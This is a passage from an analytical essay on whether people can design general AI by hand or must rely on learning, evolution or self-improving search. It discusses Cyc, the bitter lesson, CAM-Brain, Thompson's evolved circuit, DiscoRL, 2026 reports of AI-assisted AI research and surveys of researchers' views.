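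Their example also shows why such knowledge is hard to collect. Nobody has needed to tell anyone the answer, so it is unlikely to be in a textbook, and an expert asked to list everything she knows about carrots would probably not think of it. People have a great deal of this tacit knowledge, which they use without putting it into words. Lenat's staff found it by examining sentences one at a time and asking what a reader had to know already. This method works, but it uncovers only the knowledge those sentences require.

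### Exceptions to the rule

One of Cyc's assertions was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The simplest way to write this as a rule is:

- If A is facing B, then A can see B's nose and cannot see B's heart.

The rule fails in the dark, so someone has to add "unless it is dark". But A may have a torch, and the torch may have a flat battery, so each exception needs another. Both halves of the rule can be wrong during heart surgery, when a nurse can see the patient's heart but can't see the surgeon's nose because he is wearing a mask. If someone adds a rule for operating theatres, it will be wrong during a power cut unless the programmer has also specified that the rule for darkness overrides it.

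Ordinary logic handles this badly. If a conclusion follows from some statements, it still follows when you add more. A program given the original rule and the fact that A is facing B concludes that A can see B's nose, and adding the fact that the lights are off does not cancel that conclusion. If the program also has a rule that nobody can see anything in the dark, it concludes both that A can see B's nose and that A cannot.

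Cyc's builders first tried giving each assertion a number to show how certain it was. People then began adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would narrowly override another. Because any two numbers can be compared, an adjustment that settles one conflict may change the outcome of others. Lenat writes that the scheme becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. His team dropped most of the numbers. Cyc then treated an assertion as true unless there was a reason to doubt it, and compared the arguments for and against a conclusion. The staff could also state that one assertion was less likely than another.

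They also divided the assertions among hundreds of contexts, such as a wedding, a camping trip or total darkness, each with its own assumptions. A million assertions form about 500 billion pairs, any of which might conflict. Dividing the assertions evenly among 500 contexts leaves only about a billion pairs within the contexts. But real situations span contexts. A power cut during an operation belongs to two, and someone still has to write the rules for combining them.

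The blogger xianyangcb argues in *Why it is Impossible to Program a General AI Using Conventional Methods* that adding rules can never solve the problem, because every instruction also forbids something. "Add 2 to input A" forbids the program from adding 3 or deleting A. A general AI must be able to carry out almost any transformation of its inputs, so programmers have to write exceptions to these prohibitions, but each exception is another instruction and forbids something else. The task therefore becomes more complex as they get closer to a general AI.

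This does not show that the task is impossible. An instruction can have a condition attached, and then it forbids nothing when the condition is false. A general intelligence also doesn't need to add 2 and add 3 to the same number at the same moment, just as a person doesn't need to both keep a letter and burn it. And a short list of rules can be completely general, since one Turing machine with a fixed table can imitate every other. The blogger proposes a simple instruction that generates endless subsystems, each with its own rules. But something must then decide which subsystem to use in each situation, and that decision raises the same conflicts. Exceptions do create more work, but to prove the task impossible, the blogger would have to show that they never become rare enough to ignore, and people manage with imperfect rules every day.

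### The bitter lesson

Cyc was one project, but other researchers also tried to build their own understanding into programs. In a short essay that became famous among AI researchers, Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that such efforts nearly always lose in the end. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He describes the same pattern in four fields:

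- In chess, many researchers tried to capture how people understand the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves.
- In the board game Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search. Programs succeeded about twenty years later than in chess, by combining search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, some entrants to a competition in the 1970s used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation won.
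- In computer vision, researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. Neural networks replaced them.

Sutton explains this by the falling cost of computing. A researcher working on a project for a few years has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a longer period computing becomes much cheaper, and search and learning benefit most. Knowledge added by hand tends to make a program more complicated and less able to use the extra power. Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only methods for discovering things.

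The history supports Sutton about these fields, but his examples also relied on some human knowledge. The chess program of 1997 judged positions partly with knowledge that engineers and chess masters had put in by hand. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in human knowledge about pictures. So the examples show that people should leave out most of the details, but they don't show that people should leave out everything they know about the subject. Nobody can tell from these examples in advance which pieces of knowledge will be worth keeping.

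The economist Brad DeLong accepts the lesson but doubts how widely it applies. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, DeLong (2025) asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to apply, and what people should do about the rest. The question is serious because chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and immediately learn the result of each. A program that gives advice on raising a child can't test its advice that way. Language models have since made progress on many subjects without a clear winner, which weakens the objection, but they did so by learning from text that people wrote.

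That text is a form of human knowledge, although nobody arranged it into rules for a machine, so in Sutton's view today's chatbots don't fully follow the bitter lesson either. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from people, as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes.

### A short program and a long list of numbers

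The division of labour between programmer and training is easy to measure in a small chatbot. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a simple chatbot from start to finish. Training the standard version sets about 560 million numbers, or 70,000 for each line of code. If each number takes 16 binary digits, the trained model contains about nine billion binary digits, nine times what Turing thought a convincing conversation would need. A larger version has 1.9 billion numbers but needs no more code, because the main change is to a setting for the number of layers in the network.

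This comparison slightly overstates what the programmer achieved. The 8,000 lines rely on much longer libraries of other people's code. The chatbot also learns from billions of words of text, and it is far less capable than the leading commercial systems. Even so, none of those programmers specified the 560 million numbers. Typing them at one per second without a break would take almost 18 years, which is less labour than Cyc used, but nobody would know which numbers to type.

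People still make many decisions that affect what the model learns. They choose its architecture, which determines how the numbers combine to turn an input into an output. They choose an objective, which is the measure of success that training should improve, such as how well the model predicts the next word of a text. They select the data, remove poor material, and often write or commission examples of good answers. They also provide tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and the software that manages the model's memory. This software can greatly affect performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. AI systems now help with some of these jobs, but people still design the conditions under which a program acquires knowledge, much as Turing proposed.

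### What a record of failure can establish

Cyc's record is good evidence of how much work it takes to write knowledge by hand. A capable team with steady funding put in most of the 3,000 person-years Turing estimated and did not produce a general intelligence, or even a system that could go on to learn by itself. The four fields in Sutton's essay make it less likely that Cyc was just unlucky. Anyone starting a similar project today would need a good reason to expect a better result.

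Cyc's record is weaker evidence that no such project could succeed. Cyc tested one way of writing knowledge down, a form of logic, and outsiders had few chances to examine how well it worked. Nobody knows how many assertions common sense contains, so Cyc's 30 million could be most of them or a tiny fraction. A larger team or a better notation might get further. A future project could also have a trained model draft the assertions and ask people to correct them, although people would then no longer be writing the program's knowledge item by item.

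Lenat's reasoning shows how risky it is to infer impossibility from failure. He turned to writing knowledge by hand because machine learning had disappointed him, and he thought it would probably never scale up unless it started with a large stock of common sense. One of his examples was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". A program needs some knowledge of police and demonstrators to work out who "they" are, and Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions. His pessimism was reasonable given what machine learning had achieved by the early 1980s. Chatbots trained to predict text now usually interpret such sentences correctly without hand-written rules about the police.

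## The view that intelligence must be evolved or searched for

If nobody can write down what a general intelligence knows, or understand the brain well enough to copy it, people might leave the design to a search. A search tries candidate designs, scores them and keeps the better ones, so nobody needs to know in advance what a good design looks like. Natural selection produced human intelligence this way. Some researchers conclude that people will have to evolve a general intelligence or let it design itself. Others say only that such methods are more likely to succeed than designing one by hand.

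### Too complex to design

The Australian computer scientist Hugo de Garis argued in the 1990s that evolution might be the only workable way to build very complex machines, artificial brains included. He was then leading a group at ATR, a research institute in Japan. De Garis (1996), in *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. An artificial brain will need billions of artificial neurons.
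2. A system with so many parts is probably too complex for people to design.
3. An evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate. As long as the scores keep rising, it doesn't matter how complicated the candidates are inside.
4. So people can evolve an artificial brain even if they can't design or understand one.

De Garis called the property in step 3 "complexity independence". He accepted that the results would be black boxes and that this might not be good science.

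Step 2 has the same weakness as Kassan's count of synapses, because a designer can use one simple part a billion times. Step 3 is correct only while the scores keep rising. A search stalls if no small change to any candidate earns a higher score. Whether that happens depends on the task and how people score it.

### What the CAM-Brain project built

De Garis's project, CAM-Brain, began in 1993 and aimed to build a brain of a billion neurons by 2001. Its neural networks grew inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together at each step, following rules based on each cell's state and those of its neighbours. Signals moved along a trail of cells, and a signal that reached the end made the trail lengthen, turn or split. Two trails that collided could form a synapse. The sequence of signals served as the network's genes. A genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection,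 grew a network from each sequence, scored the network on a task, copied the best sequences and made random changes to the copies.

De Garis wrote the rules of the grid by hand instead of finding them by search. There were about 11,000 for a two-dimensional version and more than 140,000 for a three-dimensional one, and writing them took up most of the project's effort in its first three years. The two-dimensional version evolved a simple retina that could measure the velocity of a moving line, but it was very slow. Growing and testing a network of four neurons took 6.6 minutes on a workstation, so 100 generations of ten candidates would take 4.6 days. De Garis calculated that with a hundred of the machines he expected to exist in 2001, he could evolve a billion neurons in about two months.

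In *An artificial brain*, De Garis and Korkin (2001) describe the machine that resulted. They had switched to a much simpler grid after finding that electronic circuits could not hold so many rules. The new machine used 72 reprogrammable chips to evolve a small network, or module, in about a second. It could store 64,000 modules with 75 million neurons in total, 7.5 per cent of the original target. The modules were modest. In one simulated test, the best module got six digits wrong in a target sequence of about 110 zeros and ones.

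The 64,000 modules were meant to control a robot kitten within about two years. People would decide what each module should do, how to score it and how to connect it to the others. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour of thought per module, which comes to 32,000 hours. So evolution would produce the modules, but people would still design the brain as a whole, which de Garis had thought too complex for them.

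An undated profile, *Hugo de Garis*, reports that the builders had made four of the machines, priced at $400,000 each, and that the project had serious funding problems. It also points out that users had to specify exactly what output a module should give for each input, which is hard for a skill such as dealing with other minds. ATR ended the project in 2001 without a working control system for the kitten.

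By 2008 de Garis was directing a Chinese project to build a brain with 15,000 modules, less than a quarter of the earlier number. In *The Artilect War*, he still maintains that very intelligent machines will require evolutionary engineering. But he also writes that the fastest supercomputers are far from intelligent because their builders lack knowledge from neuroscience about how the brain uses its circuits. If builders need that knowledge, they have to understand the brain even if they use evolution. The kitten's failure is only weak evidence against evolving intelligence, since the project ran short of money and had little computing power by later standards.

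### A circuit that nobody designed

A much smaller experiment gives better evidence that a search can find designs that people don't understand. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes evolving a circuit on a reprogrammable chip at the University of Sussex. He used a 100-cell corner of the chip. Each cell could perform various simple logical functions, and the settings for all 100 took 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

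This is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly, so many people thought the task impossible. The search went as follows:

1. Start with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip and play it ten half-second bursts of tone. The score depends on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
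3. Keep the best string unchanged. Make 49 new ones from high-scoring parents, with an average of 2.7 random changes each.
4. Repeat from step 2.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By generation 3,500 the best one looked perfect on Thompson's oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. He stopped after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, having tested about 250,000 candidates out of some 10<sup>542</sup> possible settings. The search could skip nearly all of them because small changes often produced small improvements that it could build on. Earlier experiments, in which the score depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed. Thompson remarks that finding a suitable way to score candidates can be difficult.

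Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed their values. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. An engineer designing such a circuit on paper would have to consider equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it.

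The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over a range of about 10°C, but made mistakes when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Thompson's experiment shows that people can build a working device without knowing how it works, as large trained models now do on a far greater scale. The experiment doesn't show that people couldn't have designed such a device. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need much more silicon for the same task, but he conceded that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

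### Algorithms that generate AI

De Garis and Thompson evolved circuits for tasks they had chosen. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, proposes to automate almost everything, including the choice of tasks. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach. Researchers who take that approach write learning programs instead of typing in facts as Cyc's staff did, but they invent the components themselves, such as new kinds of memory or new ways to connect a network. Somebody will eventually have to combine these components.

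Clune lists dozens of possible components and expects combining them to be extremely hard, because a component that works well with some of the others may fail with the rest. Even choosing which of 50 components to include allows about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations. The successful attempts he cites combined six to thirteen components.

An AI-generating algorithm would instead search for the network's architecture, its learning algorithm, and environments to train it in. Clune considers the environments the hardest part. A program that plays Go against itself improves enormously at Go, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry because its environment contains only Go. The algorithm must therefore keep generating new environments, in a useful order. In an early experiment that Clune credits to Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley, a program generated a growing set of mazes, each solvable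 by at least one of its agents.

Scoring environments by how much intelligence they produce probably wouldn't work. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for high scores on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so there would be no basis for selecting one over another. A score can also be misleading. Engineers who rewarded devices for heating food a little faster would not have arrived at the microwave oven, which came from radar research. These examples also count against de Garis's step 3, because they suggest that scores may not keep rising when the goal is very ambitious.

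Clune gives two main reasons for his proposal. The first is that learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, a pattern Sutton also describes in "The Bitter Lesson". The second is that a search that learns as much as possible is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced human minds. He thinks his approach is more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though with "high uncertainty", and he wants researchers to pursue both, so his doubt is about which method to favor. He also writes that people will probably never know how to program a generally intelligent agent directly, but there he is contrasting direct programming with training, which the manual approach also uses.

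He expected manual research to produce the better systems in the near to middle term. So far it has, since people invented the architecture of today's large language models.

### What evolution's success cost

If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, its success proves less than Clune suggests. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. One objection is the observer-selection effect that Kosoy relied on.

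How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Suppose there are 10<sup>15</sup> suitable planets, and intelligence evolves on one in a thousand of them if evolving it is easy, and on one in 10<sup>12</sup> if it is hard. There would be 10<sup>12</sup> civilisations in the easy case and 1,000 in the hard case. On one view, people should reason as if they were a random member of the observers who actually exist. Every observer in either case sees that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so this observation favours neither case. On another view, a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies, which favours the easy case by a factor of a billion. Critics of the second view object that it would also let people settle questions in cosmology without making any astronomical observations.

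Shulman and Bostrom also point to animals such as octopuses and crows, as one of Kosoy's commenters does. Our existence did not require those animals to become clever, so observer selection cannot explain why they did. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that these considerations answer the objection wholly or partly, depending on which view is right, although the evolutionary argument faces other difficulties.

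One of these is the amount of computation required. They consider simulating 10<sup>25</sup> neurons through a billion years of evolution on computers that run for one year. If each neuron takes 1,000 operations per simulated second, the computers must perform 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> operations a second. A computer that performed 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would need 10<sup>19</sup> years. Their estimates range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second because it is uncertain how much detail the simulation needs. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting directly for intelligence, which natural selection did not do, but nobody knows by how much.

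Roman Yampolskiy's *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about programs in general. He reviews the field, finds that nobody evolves non-trivial software from scratch without human help, and attributes this to the amount of computation required. One estimate he uses treats all the DNA on Earth as a computer that performs about 10<sup>39</sup> operations a second, roughly 10<sup>22</sup> times as many as the fastest supercomputer of the mid-2010s. Most of that activity is in microbes and has nothing to do with intelligence, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computation an AGI would need. But both estimates show that evolution's success is no reason to expect a simple imitation of it to succeed.

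Training a neural network takes much less computation than evolving one. A genetic algorithm gets only a score from each test of a candidate, and finds by trial and error which changes raise it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates for each of a network's billions of adjustable numbers whether a slight increase would make the errors larger or smaller. It works only if people have designed the network so that this calculation is possible.

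### A seed that improves itself

Another way to reduce the computation needed is to have an intelligent program choose the changes instead of trying them at random. The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one. Yudkowsky later used "seed AI" to mean a program that people would write to understand and improve its own code. Each version would be better than the last at finding improvements, and people would have to write only the first.

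One objection is that the first version must already be good at designing programs. If people don't know what would make a program more intelligent, it is hard to see how they could write a program that could design a more intelligent one.

Self-improvement can stop early if a program makes itself faster but no better at finding improvements. For example, a compiler translates code that people can read into instructions for a processor, and an optimising compiler produces faster instructions. If programmers use an optimising compiler to compile its own code, they get a compiler that runs faster. But the faster compiler makes the same translations as before, so using it to compile that code again changes nothing.

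Even a program that improves this ability may soon reach a limit. Suppose the first revision raises its skill by 10 points, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never exceed 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points. If each revision instead adds at least as much as the last, the total grows without limit. A seed AI would need to be above some threshold of this kind, much as von Neumann thought self-reproducing machines would.

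This objection doesn't prove that people cannot write such a seed. The seed doesn't have to match a human designer at everything, and it can test changes whose effects it can't predict. But the objection does show that programmers would still have to do the hardest part. They could avoid this by starting from a trained model that already writes good code, but then the seed's skill would come from data, and self-improvement would no longer be an alternative to machine learning.

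### Whether people should write the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who thinks people could build a brain-like AGI without fully understanding the brain, also thinks they will design its learning algorithm themselves. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he rejects a scenario with three features:

- People write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one.
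- The outer algorithm does most of the design work, and people don't understand the result.
- The inner algorithm is an AGI by itself, and can go on learning without the outer one.

He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that programmers write for a learning system. A person's lifetime learning then corresponds to training, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Evolution's only counterpart is the engineers who write the code.

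Byrnes argues that automatic search suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are extremely complicated, such as a program that recognises trucks. That program can run thousands of times a second, and it has to allow for every shape and colour of truck. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but rest on fairly simple principles, such as that things seen before are likely to appear again.

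Byrnes also expects a single trial of an AGI's learning algorithm to take weeks or months, because the system would have to learn about the world from scratch. At a month per trial, Thompson's 250,000 trials would take more than 20,000 years if run one at a time. Byrnes argues that nobody would wait for such a search, and that programmers would instead examine each result and think about what to change.

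An algorithm found by search might also run slowly. If it needed to store and retrieve items, for example, the search might produce an inefficient imitation of computer memory out of matrix multiplications, while a programmer would use the computer's memory directly.

The comparison of genome to code explains what people would have to write, but it doesn't show that they can write it. Byrnes relied partly on history to argue that they can. He wrote that every learning algorithm his readers had heard of was "directly invented, understood, and programmed by humans". He acknowledged that an automated search had given GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, a limited ability to learn from its input, but he didn't count this because he doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. He also allowed that a search might have discovered some other learning algorithms, but he knew of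 none with state-of-the-art results.

### Learning rules that a program discovered

An exception already existed when Byrnes wrote. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how an agent changes after it acts and receives a reward. A simple hand-written rule makes an action more likely if it earned more than the agent had predicted. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that discovered an entire rule, including what the agent should predict. The program learned the rule on toy problems, and agents that used it made some progress on Atari video games. They did not reach the state of the art, so Byrnes's qualification still held.

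It no longer does. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much more powerful rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Its discovery worked like this:

1. A neural network, the meta-network, takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Its numbers start out random, so at first the rule is useless.
2. Many agents learn in different games, all using this rule.
3. A second learning process calculates how to adjust the meta-network so that the agents would perform better.
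4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the rule gradually improves.

The search found the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and it also worked well in types of game the search had not used. A later version, Disco103, was found using a wider range of games. According to the project's report, DiscoRL matches or beats the best existing rules on several difficult benchmarks. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), an outside paper, likewise describes it as able to match or surpass human-designed objectives. The paper adds that cooperative games pose a further difficulty because each agent's partner is also learning, which keeps changing the problem.

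DiscoRL refutes Byrnes's generalisation about the past and weakens his argument that learning algorithms are a bad fit for automatic search. But people still contributed a great deal. They chose the games and the form of the agents, and they wrote the process that adjusts the meta-network. They also decided that agents should make predictions, though not what the predictions should mean.

Discovering the best version of Disco57 also took roughly 34 billion steps of play, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure with simpler agents and about 150 times less experience. A search this long is practical in video games because a computer can play them quickly. If an AGI's learning algorithm takes months to show whether it works, Byrnes's objection still applies.

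It is also unclear which search methods are best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that learning such algorithms from data is becoming more popular, but that researchers had hardly compared the ways of doing it.

### How much AI development AI systems did in 2026

The leading laboratories now use AI systems for much of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

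OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had achieved an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says "people still set our research priorities" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The companies measured all this themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to rate who led the work. Counting code also doesn't measure who contributed the ideas, since one line may express an important discovery and a thousand others may be routine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

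In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Outside the laboratories, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study in which AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent.

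Even if the companies' figures are accurate, they don't show that people could not have done the work without AI. Until early 2025, people wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code, and with it they produced models good enough to take over most of the coding. Human programmers were therefore sufficient for that stage. They might also have been sufficient for the next one, but no leading laboratory is giving up AI assistance to find out.

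To show that people needed AI's help, someone would have to identify a particular step that people could not have taken themselves, even with more time. DiscoRL is not an example, because some hand-designed rules perform about as well. If AI assistance only saves time, it shows at most that people working alone would take longer, perhaps too long for anyone to pay for. People and AI systems would probably work together on any AGI built in the next few years, so its success would not show whether people could have built it alone.

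## Telling a reasoned doubt from a research preference

De Garis and Clune both recommend search, so their positions are easy to confuse. De Garis claimed that artificial brains would be too complex for people to design. Clune claims only that an automated search is more likely to succeed first, not that people cannot design a general intelligence.

A doubt is reasoned if it follows from stated premises that could be false and applies to every method those premises cover. A preference is a ranking of methods by expected return or by the researcher's taste or training. Either can be sensible or mistaken.

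Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives a reasoned doubt. He argues that today's generative models, and any successors we can foresee, cannot become AGIs because people do most of the work for them. People supply well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, leaving the model only simple computations such as gradient descent. This claim could turn out to be false, or stop being true. The argument also applies to hand-written programs, which depend on people for everything, so anyone it persuades should be at least as doubtful about Cyc.

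*Position* (2026) states a preference for "agentic" AI, systems that coordinate models and tools instead of relying on one large model. It accepts that enlarging a single model works but argues that each increase brings a smaller gain than the last, so it recommends paying more attention to agentic systems.

### Four tests

Researchers rarely say which of the two they are expressing. Four questions help to find out:

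- Do they exempt their own method without giving a reason? Someone who thinks that Gödel's theorems rule out a hand-written AGI, but not an evolved one on the same computer, needs to explain the difference.
- Do they give a quantity or a limit? Kassan's estimate of 20 trillion errors rests on a mistake, but readers can see how he got it and where he went wrong. Nobody can check the bare statement that the brain is too complex.
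- Do they name an observation that would count against them? Landgrebe and Smith did so when they predicted that machines would fail on new material.
- When such an observation came, did they change their minds?

Someone who fails all four tests may still be right, because the tests show only how far a doubt rests on reasons that other people can examine. The last two tests don't suit purely mathematical claims. A critic of the halting problem theorem, for example, would have to find a mistake in the proof, because no observation could count against the theorem.

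### A billion neurons by 2001

De Garis was unusually willing to give numbers, and he put his target and deadline in the title of a 1995 paper, *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001*. In November 1996, Damien Broderick forwarded de Garis's latest statement to a mailing list in *de Garis brain project*: "We already have 10 million neurons, and expect to achieve our target on time." Thirteen months later, Broderick reported in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* (1997) that de Garis's website had the same sentence, still with 10 million neurons.

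The machine's capacity grew much more slowly than the plan required. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, put it at up to 40 million neurons, and by February 2001 de Garis and Korkin were aiming for 75 million. In August 2002, Broderick's *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* reposted an explanation in which de Garis blamed the project's problems on a dispute over payment for the machine and the bankruptcy of Starlab, the Brussels laboratory where he then worked. He wrote "It will happen" and still thought the basic idea was valid.

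Those misfortunes may well have ended the project, but they don't explain why he missed the target. It had already shrunk to 75 million neurons months before the bankruptcy.

He also exempted part of his own method, since his plans for the robot kitten left people to design the brain as a whole. *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the Krasnow Institute's abstract for one of his talks, mentions a further plan for Japan, in which 2,000 engineers would build a brain of ten million modules between 2000 and 2005. Each engineer would have had to specify about four modules every working day.

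His forecast gave a quantity and a deadline, so events could refute it, and they did. They have not refuted his doubt about design, which gave neither. He did change his mind about evolution, at least for a time. In the same 2002 account, he wrote that quantum computers could test every candidate at once and predicted that they would "largely kill off" evolutionary computing. (They can't simply pick out the best candidate this way. If a search has no structure to exploit, the number of steps a quantum computer needs is roughly the square root of the number of candidates, which for Thompson's 10<sup>542</sup> circuits is still 10<sup>271</sup>.) Evolution was therefore his preferred kind of search, and he was ready to replace it with another kind while still doubting that people could design a brain.

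### Not for a couple of centuries

In 2008, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published several experts' views on the "singularity", a predicted point at which machines overtake people. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter allowed that it might happen someday, but said, "I doubt it will happen in the next couple of centuries." He thought life and intelligence were far more complex than believers supposed.

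His reason applies to every method, so he made no exceptions. He gave a quantity but no calculation to support it. He named no observation that would count against his claim, and it is hard to tell what would have, short of the singularity itself.

Even so, in a 2023 interview after ChatGPT appeared, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse people. Events had not refuted his forecast, which still had most of two centuries to run, but he changed his mind because programs were already doing things he had thought were far off. If he had listed some of those things in 2008, other people could also have used his doubt to judge the progress of AI.

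### Preferring one route without ruling out the other

Suppose a funder can pay for either of two research routes, which cost £1 billion each. She thinks that a learning program has a 30 per cent chance of producing an AGI and that a hand-written program has a 10 per cent chance. An AGI would be worth £20 billion to her. Her expected profits are:

- Learning program: 0.3 × £20 billion − £1 billion = £5 billion.
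- Hand-written program: 0.1 × £20 billion − £1 billion = £1 billion.

If she can afford only one, she should choose the learning program. But she would happily pay for the hand-written program if it were the only way to build a general intelligence.

If an AGI were worth only £5 billion to her, the hand-written program would lose her £0.5 billion on average. She would refuse to fund it, although she would still give it one chance in ten of working. Someone who thought it impossible would refuse however much an AGI was worth. So one way to tell a preference from a belief in impossibility is to ask whether the person would fund the program if an AGI were worth more.

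She might pay for both routes. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37, so the hand-written program adds 7 percentage points to her chance. With a £20 billion prize, that increase is worth £1.4 billion, which is more than the hand-written program costs. A second team working on the learning program would add 21 points if its chances were independent of the first team's, but nothing if both teams would fail for the same reason.

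A researcher's training can also be a good reason to prefer one approach. Someone who has spent twenty years on logic-based systems may be more likely to succeed with them than with neural networks, even if the opposite is true for most people.

### What researchers say in surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes some results from a poll of the audience at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of 123 people, 50 thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 19 of 89 thought that people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Doubt about understanding the brain was therefore probably not the only reason for pessimism, although fewer people answered the second question.

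In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to take a survey: participants in conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They received 170 replies. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose several. Of the respondents, 48 per cent chose cognitive science, 40 per cent neural networks, 36 per cent large datasets, 29 per cent evolutionary methods and 21 per cent logic-based systems. A third chose the option for methods that nobody yet knew.

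About 30 people (18 per cent) in Müller and Bostrom's survey ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but most of them may not have firmly believed that such a machine was impossible. When asked by what year it would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, only seven people in the whole survey answered "never", so at least 23 of the 30 either named a year or skipped the question.

The groups mostly agreed about methods but differed sharply on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in detail on a computer. Forty-six per cent of the participants in the AGI conferences ticked it, but none of the most-cited authors did. Both groups could read the same research, so the difference may have more to do with their interests and training than with the evidence.

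The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report by 24 experienced researchers, along with a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them from universities. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates the question of whether larger systems will keep improving from the question of whether the improvements will be enough for general intelligence. A respondent who doubted either one could have answered "unlikely".

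AAAI also asked about particular methods, though many respondents skipped these questions. Of those who answered about reasoning, 62 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered about robots and other embodied AI, 35 per cent agreed that artificial evolution was a promising route. According to The Decoder, the report lists specific weaknesses of current systems, such as their inability to learn continuously. These weaknesses are reasons for doubt, but nobody knows how many respondents had them in mind.

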